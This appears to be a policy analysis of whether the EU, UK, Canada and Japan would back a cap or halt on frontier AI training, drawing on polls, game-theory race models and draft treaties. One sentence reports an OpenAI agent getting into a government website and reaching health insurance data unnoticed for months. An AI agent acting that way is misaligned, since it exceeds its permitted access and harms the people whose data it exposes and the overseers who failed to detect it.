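No poll since September 2026 seems to have asked people in these four economies whether they want a slowdown or a cap on training, but older polls give some idea. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It found that 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. The safety law would be a form of oversight. The ban would go further than anything the four governments have proposed, though it would restrict AI's abilities without capping the size of training runs.

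People probably hold this view less firmly than these numbers suggest. A campaign group paid for the poll, and few respondents would have had a settled opinion on smarter-than-human AI. Support might fall if the question mentioned slower growth or later medical treatments. It might also have risen since the poll because of the incidents of 2026. For example, in the week of the Security Council meeting, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached health insurance data, and that nobody had noticed for three months.

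In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries a vaguer question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About 45 percent of Canadians were more concerned than excited, compared with 39 percent in Britain, 35 percent in France, 29 percent in Germany and 28 percent in Japan. These results fit the responses of Canada's government, which has done the most, and Japan's, which has talked the most about catching up. They don't fit those of Germany and Britain, since Germans were less concerned than Britons but Germany's chancellor signed the Call and Britain's prime minister did not. Worry about AI in daily life is a poor measure of support for a cap, because someone can worry about chatbots in schools and have no view on large training runs.

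## Does a low cost make a country a natural backer of limits?

The last step of the argument is to infer what a government will do from what a halt would cost its country. Political scientists studied a similar inference in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments were negotiating treaties on cross-border pollution.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, sorted countries by two things. One was vulnerability, meaning how badly the pollution harmed the country. The other was abatement cost, meaning what the country would spend on reducing the pollution, as a share of GDP. Rating each as high or low gives four groups:

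| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

"The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy" (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) sorts countries by how vulnerable they are to an environmental problem and how much it would cost them to reduce it. A country with low costs is a "pusher" if it is highly vulnerable and a "bystander" if it is not. A country with high costs is an "intermediate" if it is highly vulnerable and a "dragger" if it is not. The paper predicts that pushers will demand the strictest rules, draggers will resist them, and the other two groups will fall in between. A low cost is therefore not enough to make a country a natural backer of limits. The argument for a halt treats countries as vulnerable because it assumes that continued frontier training would harm them, so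 a low cost makes a country a pusher only if that assumption is true and its government believes it.

The scheme has a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) reported in a later review, *National Self-interest*, that it had largely predicted countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer. On acid rain, it explained only the pushers well, and most countries in the other three groups did little. Rowlands applied it to climate policy, where countries could respond in three ways, and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

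It also treats each country as a single actor. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, a treaty to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent, but Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

Positions changed when governments learned something new about the harm or the cost. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how much damage it had done to their forests. Countries accepted stricter rules on ozone as substitutes for the harmful chemicals became cheaper. Governments have not seen comparable damage from a loss of control over AI, so their positions depend more on what they believe about the future.

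### Where the four economies fall

The scheme compares countries in the same negotiation, so the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan all count as low-cost. On the earlier assumptions, their users would lose between 1.6 and 4.8 percent of a year's GDP over ten years. American users would lose 6.4 percent if they gained as much from new models as British users but adopted them in one year instead of three. The US would also lose far more in profits and investment.

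Countries are harder to rank by vulnerability because a loss of control over AI would harm them all. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their classification becomes less reliable when countries hardly differ. Whether a country is a pusher or a bystander here depends mostly on how likely its government thinks a catastrophe is and how much of that risk it expects a halt to remove. The table values a life at the same multiple of income as in the United States, and leaves out losses on shares and the danger of domination by another country.

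| | Users' loss, percent of one year's GDP | Fall in each resident's risk of death that would make up for it | Share of a 1 percent risk the halt must remove | Share of a 0.1 percent risk the halt must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Canada | 4.8 | 1 in 2,100 | 5% | 48% |
| EU | 3.0 | 1 in 3,400 | 3% | 30% |
| Japan | 1.6 | 1 in 6,300 | 2% | 16% |

A government that puts the risk at 1 percent should push for a halt even if it expects the halt to remove little of that risk. At 0.1 percent, the British and Canadian governments would have to believe that a two-year halt removes almost half the risk for it to be worth the cost, which is a lot to expect from a measure that may only postpone the risk. At 0.01 percent, even a halt that removed all the risk would not be worth its cost to any of the four, and they would be bystanders at best.

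Japan has the least to lose from a halt, so it would push hardest for limits if all four governments held the same beliefs. In 2026, though, Canada did the most, Japan was among the most cautious, and none of the four proposed a cap. Their beliefs may differ, but a country with little to lose might hold back for at least four other reasons.

### Five reasons to hold back

Doubt about the risk is the simplest explanation, and Britain offers some evidence for it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In public, though, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has sounded convinced of the risk. He told the UN General Assembly in September that people must listen to the industry's own warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Burnham*). On 30 November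 he told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither statement includes a probability, and a minister can sincerely call a risk serious while putting it at 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify a halt.

A country that hopes to produce frontier AI sees more to lose from a halt. Constantin (2026), in *A cover for the negligence*, reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told CNBC that his company would not slow down and that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence". Constantin also reports that in October Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, and that the head of the German translation company DeepL said "we need our own models".

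If French ministers gave Mistral a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $900 billion, about what Anthropic was worth in June, that chance would be worth $90 billion, or about 2.7 percent of France's GDP. A low cap that eliminated that chance would nearly double France's cost from a halt, if French users lost the EU's average of 3.0 percent. France would keep only part of the gain, since foreign investors own some of Mistral. A common cap at the leaders' level would improve Mistral's chances, so its ambitions are a reason to oppose only a low cap.

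Even a halt that benefited the country as a whole could lack supporters, because the benefit would be spread thinly while the losses would be concentrated. If a halt brought Germany a net gain of 1 percent of one year's GDP, spread over ten years, each resident would gain about €540 in total, or roughly a euro a week. Few people would campaign for that, but an AI company whose next model had become illegal would lobby the government immediately.

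Germany's conduct in September partly fits this. Loeve and colleagues reported that companies, the industry association and the digital ministry all rejected a slowdown or a halt. Nobody in their report speaks for users or for the people a slowdown might protect. Days later, Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the Call for Control, which threatened no German company's business. But the ministry may have reached its view without lobbying. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would also barely affect Black Forest Labs, the best-known German objector.

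Britain's reliance on American technology and protection gives it a reason to keep quiet about limits even if its ministers believe the warnings. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a technology agreement that the two countries have only partly revived. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. Talks on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules have stalled, and Washington has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

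Burnham met Donald Trump on 22 September, three days after Trump had come out against a slowdown. Britain had still not signed the Call, Wingate (2026) reported that day in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. In his UN speech, Burnham described Britain as America's closest ally and took the danger seriously, so reliance on the US explains Britain's failure to sign better than doubt about the danger does. But reliance cannot be decisive, because Canada sells most of its exports to the US and signed both the Call and the Paris declaration. Burnham may also have preferred to launch his own initiative.

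Finally, a country can benefit from other countries' restraint without helping to bring it about. If Norway and Canada persuaded the US and China to stop, people in Japan would be just as safe as people in Norway, whatever the Japanese government had done. Japan stayed out of the Call and apparently joined the Paris declaration after others had written it. Its aim of becoming the third AI power explains this at least as well as free riding does, since free riders want the result and nothing Japan's leaders have said suggests they want a halt.

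Somebody also has to be the first to push for limits. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss a study by Kawashima, who interviewed experts in five industrialised countries about climate policy. Interviewees in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan thought individual leaders had been decisive and had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost. The Norwegian and Canadian prime ministers may have played a similar part in 2026.

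### What it costs to campaign

A halt that would cost a country little may still be costly to campaign for. The country bears the cost of the halt only if it happens, but it bears the cost of campaigning either way. Campaigning is worthwhile if *p* × *N* > *K*, where *N* is the country's net gain from a halt, *p* is how much its campaign raises the chance of one, and *K* is the cost of the campaign.

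Suppose a halt would bring Britain a net gain of 2 percent of GDP, or £60 billion, and a British campaign would raise the chance of a halt by 1 percentage point. The campaign would be worth £600 million. Britain sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the US. If American retaliation cost Britain income worth a tenth of those sales, or £6 billion, the campaign would have to raise the chance by 10 points to break even. Even if the halt cost British users nothing, which would raise the net gain to 6.8 percent of GDP, the campaign would have to raise the chance by about 3 points.

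Washington made its tariff threat over digital taxes, not AI limits, so the £6 billion is only an illustration. It still shows why a government can sincerely prefer a halt and do nothing to bring one about. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht raises a related objection to a proposed coalition that would threaten sabotage to stop AI development. He thinks any member that defected would gain a lot and leave the others with more of the burden.

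Countries give up far less by campaigning for oversight. They could sign the Call without changing any law, and the number of signatories grew from 20 at launch to about 30 by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

### Backing oversight to keep influence

Some governments may support oversight because it gives them a role, even if they don't want a cap. In the ozone and acid rain negotiations, countries that hoped to sell pollution-control technology favoured stricter rules. The closest equivalent in AI is expertise in testing models, which Britain has through its AI Security Institute. That expertise gives Britain a reason to want more testing, but not a cap.

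Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for global AI standards. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of King Charles's September meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on UK-US relations, drafted them. Britain had therefore reached Google, which had not appeared on the lists of signatories in Paris.

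This kind of influence depends on the developers' goodwill. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every testing body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its results. A government that campaigned for a cap could lose its early access to models. If it succeeded, the most important negotiations would be about how many operations to allow and how to inspect data centres. The US and China would dominate those talks because they have most of the world's AI compute.

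Britain would act much the same way if its ministers wanted a cap but thought oversight was the most they could get. If Washington and Beijing proposed a cap, Britain's response would help show whether it wanted a cap or only influence. A government that wanted only influence would probably argue over its own role in the agreement, while one that wanted a cap would sign quickly.

### What game theory adds

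*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the common view that a self-interested state must keep racing. It models two superpowers trying to build superintelligence, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which chooses to race or to pause. A catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced, and then the chance is 15 percent. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 (the loser does equally well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe means a loss of *C* for each player.

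A player that races while the other pauses is more likely to win, so each has a temptation to cheat. Whether it gives in depends mainly on *C*. For two evenly matched players, the formulas in the appendix give these results:

| | Both race | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Both pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
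| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), little uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the first row, each state would keep to a pause if it trusted the other to do the same and thought a catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. In the middle column, the obstacle is trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *The Manhattan Trap*, and recommended a system for verifying that neither side is cheating.

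A pause can fail when the race is uneven. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning if both pause, and the first row's other assumptions hold. Once *C* passed about 1, the frontrunner would pause regardless of what the laggard did. The laggard would keep racing until *C* passed 3.7, because a reckless sprint would be its best chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national AI safety institutes. The declaration and the institutes are oversight measures, so they show concern about the risk but are little evidence of whether any state would accept a moratorium.

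Britain and Japan are not in the model, but its payoff formula can be applied to a country that has no chance of winning and whose result depends only on whether the winner pauses or races. Such a country gets 1 − *W* if the winner pauses and 0.85 × (1 − *W*) − 0.15 × *C* if the winner races. It gains 0.15 × (1 − *W* + *C*) when the winner pauses, which is positive for any *C* above zero. With *W* at 0.7 and *C* at 1, the gain is about 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win. A country that cannot win would want the others to pause even when they would rather race.

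That supports the claim that such countries are natural backers of limits, with two large qualifications. In the model, users lose nothing when the leaders pause. If users lost more than 0.2 in this example, the country would prefer the race. Pausing also removes all the danger in the model. If a pause only cut the risk from 15 to 12 percent, the gain would fall to about 0.04, and a much smaller loss to users would cancel it.

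The result changes again if a country has some hope of winning. If the winner takes everything and the country has a 1 percent chance of winning when everyone pauses, then with little uncertainty, racing while the others pause would raise that chance to 4.3 percent. The country would be tempted to race unless *C* was above 4.1, though it would still rather everyone paused than everyone raced. Such a country could campaign for a cap and then try to get around it, so the leaders would have reason to ask for inspections in France and Japan as well as in the US and China.

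A country with no chance at all has no such temptation, but its choice to race or pause also has no effect on its result in the formula. It can improve that result only by changing what the contenders do.

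## Could a coalition of these countries bring limits about?

These countries' influence over the superpowers may not last. Amadori and colleagues' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the paper that describes the Vassal's Wager, warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies. The same group has since drafted a treaty that would let middle powers use that leverage while they still have it. It is the most developed plan of its kind, and it can begin without the US or China.

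### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The treaty is a way to push other countries to accept limits. A separate agreement, which members would want every country to join, would set those limits and provide for inspections to check them.

Treaty members would control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict imports of AI services from them. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids members to sell certain chemicals to non-members.

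Members would also agree in advance on red lines in AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together, so the target would have to spread its retaliation across all of them. The treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

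The self-defence clause would probably carry little weight. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have argued for decades about whether that covers an attack that has not happened yet. Members could agree among themselves that a training run counts as an armed attack, but that would not bind the US or China. The threat is also hard to believe from these countries, since the US is committed to defending Japan, Canada, the UK and most of the EU.

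The drafters justify such severe measures by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, they argue, but a country that automated every bottleneck in AI research would keep extending its lead until nobody could resist it. They hope each new member would increase the losses from staying out, and that eventually one superpower might join in order to isolate the other. With the four economies already members, the coalition would have 52 percent of world GDP if the US joined and 43 percent if China did. The drafters accept that this could come too late, because a government that thinks superintelligence is within reach may put up with enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

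### Who would have to join

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. These thresholds are meant to ensure that the group is large enough to put real pressure on a superpower but can form without one. Until the treaty took effect, no country would bear the consequences of a confrontation.

At market exchange rates, the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan easily pass the GDP test, with about $33.9 trillion of the world's $128 trillion in the IMF's 2026 figures. They barely pass when GDP is measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Their combined share is then 20.6 percent, the sum of country shares from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), with the EU's share completed using the world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). At purchasing-power parity, the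 treaty would fail the test without Canada, the smallest of the four.

| Share of the world total, percent (rounded) | GDP at market exchange rates | GDP at purchasing-power parity | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17.8 | 13.8 | 5.6 |
| Japan | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| UK | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Canada | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| All four | 26.5 | 20.6 | 8.5 |
| All four and India | 29.7 | 28.8 | 26.7 |
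| All four, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico, Türkiye and South Africa | 33.5 | About 30 | About 21 |

They fail the population test by 11.5 percentage points. India alone would close the gap. Without India, it would take something like the six countries in the last row, which would bring the total to just over 20 percent. IMF and UN population estimates give different exact shares but the same result.

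India would know that the treaty depended on it, and could ask for compute or trade concessions. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar threshold, and after the US withdrew in 2001 it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India might also object to a low cap as discriminatory if it left American companies with the best models. It has refused since 1968 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for the same reason, because that treaty lets some countries keep their weapons. The problem with the six-country route is that Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia would have to restrict trade with China, a fellow member of the BRICS group, as well as with the US.

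Neither test measures how much a coalition could hurt a superpower. The EU and India together would pass both tests without Japan, whose chip suppliers would remain free to sell to anyone. The Netherlands and Japan, which control some of the most important chipmaking inputs, have 4.5 percent of world GDP and under 2 percent of the world's people. A large population would make the treaty more legitimate and spread retaliation more widely, but the coalition would have more members to keep together.

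### A treaty that starts with the superpowers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposes the opposite order. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty led by the US and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the US halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but no others did, the next country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. Other countries therefore matter mainly because they could break the agreement.

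The EU, the UK, Canada and Japan would have little say in running the halt. An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would take every major decision by consensus. It could invite other countries to its debates and later admit some as members, most likely those with particular leverage over AI. Countries outside the Council could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the Council would be free to ignore. The Council's members would pay the regular budget.

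The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would check the training code, so a French company training a fairly small model in Paris would need China's permission. At the speed per chip assumed earlier for Jupiter, Britain's Isambard-AI would need approval for any run longer than about an hour and a half, and would reach the 10²⁴ limit after just over six days.

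This low common cap would lock in the leaders' advantage and end any hope of catching up during the halt. Better algorithms would not help the followers catch up either, because the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would match today's 10²⁴ in about four years, so they see no way to make a cap last without controlling research as well. MIRI says a member state would make it illegal for its citizens to fund, teach or publish the banned research anywhere, including abroad.

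Leaving would be hard. A country would have to give a year's notice (Finke recommends four months) and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For the Netherlands, that could include the machines in ASML's factories.

In return, members would get access to supervised compute, and poorer ones would get technical help. Countries that stayed out would lose their supply of AI chips and could face sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft recognises a right, as a last resort, to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence.

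The two plans can be combined, since Amadori's group suggests MIRI's articles as a model for the limits its coalition would press others to accept. The EU or Canada could then spend years forcing the US and China into an agreement and end up governed by a council on which it had no seat. A coalition would do better to settle who gets seats before applying any pressure.

### How large the penalties would have to be

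The middle-power treaty relies on deterrence, but MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors will want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so a coalition has to make it impossible for them to build it. The paper compares the US and China to the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, who set aside their hostility to fight Germany. The comparison depends on both governments seeing the same danger, and MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear than an invasion.

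The two-player model by Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much deterrence would be needed. In one case, two superpowers are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. A player that races while the other pauses then wins about 82 percent of the time. Racing is worth 0.57 of a safe win and pausing is worth 0.50, so a penalty of 0.07 would be enough to prevent cheating. If the other player is already racing, racing is worth 0.28 and pausing 0.06, so the penalty has to be 0.22, about three times as large.

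Suppose the US government valued a safe win at one year's GDP, and a full embargo by the coalition cost the US 2 percent of GDP a year. Washington would stop while China raced only if it expected the embargo to last nearly 11 years or more. If China had already stopped, an expected embargo of less than four years would be enough. The values are invented, but the ratio between the two cases comes from the model. Middle powers would have a much better chance of sustaining an agreement between the superpowers than of forcing one on them.

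### Chip equipment and materials

The Dutch and Japanese governments can refuse export licences for chipmaking equipment, but an embargo on ASML's machines would affect the US only indirectly. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, but TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants in Taiwan. The Netherlands would therefore have to cut off Taiwan, which depends on the US for its defence. South Korea would also matter because its companies make memory chips.

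The embargo would also work slowly, because chipmakers would keep the machines they already have. Suppose American AI companies own 150 units of compute and now buy 100 more each year. If chipmakers kept expanding, those purchases could grow by half every year, and the companies would own 525 units after two years. If an embargo held purchases at 100 units a year, they would own 350, which is a third less but still more than twice what they started with. Refusing materials and repairs would act faster, since ASML's engineers maintain its machines and some chemicals cannot be stored for long.

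Customers also look for other suppliers. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean companies found substitutes and started making more of the chemicals at home, and Japan relaxed the controls in 2023 after its own exporters had lost business.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir of Deakin University draws a similar lesson from American controls on China. Within a year of Washington tightening them, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, and Amir concludes that capability moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. He overstates the failure of the controls, because SMIC made those chips with older ASML machines, and China, which cannot buy ASML's best ones, has about a seventh as much AI compute as the US. An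 embargo can hold a country back for years, but the US had help from the Netherlands and Japan, and a coalition acting against the US would have to do without American suppliers.

Washington could respond to a Dutch embargo by stopping ASML's production, because ASML's most advanced machines need American parts, including light-source parts that a subsidiary makes in San Diego. China could retaliate in other ways. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers were soon short of basic chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Forethought recommends that governments offer Washington the loyalty of their chip suppliers in exchange for access, but a government cannot do that while also using those suppliers to demand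 limits.

### Access to their markets

A developer could accept a cap on training to keep selling in Europe. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the Act doesn't cover models that are trained elsewhere and never sold in the EU. Making sales conditional on a worldwide cap would probably take a new law, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The UK, Canada and Japan have no comparable powers.

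If the four economies accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's expected future profits, losing them permanently would cost shareholders about $225 billion at the company's June valuation. Losing them for a year would cost far less, so a company that expected the coalition to give in would keep training.

A ban on American models would hurt the coalition's own users first. If firms in these countries earned an extra 1 percent of GDP from those models, and could replace half of that with Mistral, Cohere and open-weight models, the ban would cost them 0.5 percent of GDP a year from the day it began. That is close to the average yearly loss a two-year halt would cause the UK over ten years. The import restrictions in the middle-power treaty carry the same cost, depending on how strictly members applied them.

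A ban would barely affect Chinese developers, who earn little in these economies and release many open-weight models. If the pressure slowed only American developers, it would help China catch up, and the US government would raise that objection.

The US government has also punished smaller measures than this. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

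### Data centres on their territory

A host government can shut down a data centre in a day by ordering it closed or cutting its power. The effect on frontier training would be small because most of the large clusters are in the US. If American companies lost a tenth of their compute this way but kept tripling their total every year, as in the earlier example, they would make up the loss in about five weeks. The host would lose local AI services straight away, and probably later investment too.

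Scher and colleagues mention that the US and China could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. The superpowers might welcome this, and it would give a middle power a part in enforcing a halt, but both sides would have to believe that the host would act. China might doubt that Canada or Japan would destroy American chips, so a country less closely allied with the US would be a better choice.

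### Diplomacy, testing and inspection

Amir argues that AI could borrow red lines, declared thresholds, crisis hotlines and some verification from nuclear arms control, but not the power to enforce them. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent that are spread across the world economy. He thinks middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can draft and legitimise rules that rivals would not propose to each other. He recommends starting with a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force and another that the major powers must have direct lines for crises involving automated systems. Each country would gain from following these rules whatever its rivals did.

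A training cap is a different kind of rule, because a country that obeys it alone falls behind. Amir is right that middle powers cannot make a cap hold by drafting it well. His point about inspection is weaker, since inspectors would check chips instead of models. Scher and colleagues estimate that one advanced AI chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Progress in algorithms is much harder to detect, which supports Amir's argument.

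Finke gives another reason why other countries' opinions might matter. If neither superpower can switch off the other's data centres, each would comply with limits mainly to protect its reputation. A good reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those that lack it, though Finke is unsure whether they will.

Middle powers may achieve more by offering expertise in inspection than by making threats, because in the game-theory model distrust is often all that keeps the superpowers from pausing. They could start reducing that distrust without anyone's permission by paying for trial inspections, studying satellite images of data centres, and helping to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that show what a chip is doing. This would cost much less than an embargo and give Washington less reason to retaliate, although Washington could still withhold models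 from foreign testing institutes.

Nuclear test monitoring is a good precedent, but a slow one. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, a group of scientists from East and West began working out how a worldwide network of seismometers could detect secret nuclear tests. Their work shaped the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has not yet entered into force, partly because neither the US nor China has ratified it.

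### Keeping a coalition together

Critics of the middle-power treaty point out that Washington could offer each member a separate deal instead of fighting the whole coalition, with the best terms for the first to leave. One of the drafters called this a good point that they had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested heavy penalties for members who defect. Otherwise the drafters rely on members' convictions, because they think a government would be hard to tempt if it believed that even the best outcome of the race was an America powerful enough to end its independence.

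Members would also be unequally exposed to American tariffs. Canada's goods exports to the US are worth about a sixth of its GDP, compared with about 2 percent for Britain, so the same tariff would do far more damage to Canada. The coalition could compensate the worst-hit members. If tariffs cost Canada 1.5 percent of its GDP, or about $37 billion a year, sharing the loss would cost the four economies 0.11 percent of their combined GDP. They have no fund for this, and would need to set one up before the tariffs arrived.

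The EU can also impose sanctions only if all 27 member governments agree. The middle-power treaty requires its members to move from export controls to sanctions together and on schedule, and a single EU government could stop the EU from doing so. Hungary repeatedly delayed EU sanctions on Russia, even though most EU members regarded Russia as a direct threat.

Canada and Norway have led a treaty without the great powers before. They were among the main sponsors of the 1997 convention against landmines, which most countries joined but the US, China and Russia never did. Members only had to give up their own mines, so the convention provoked no retaliation. Even so, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. All five also count on American forces for that defence, and the EU would need each of their votes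 to sanction the United States.
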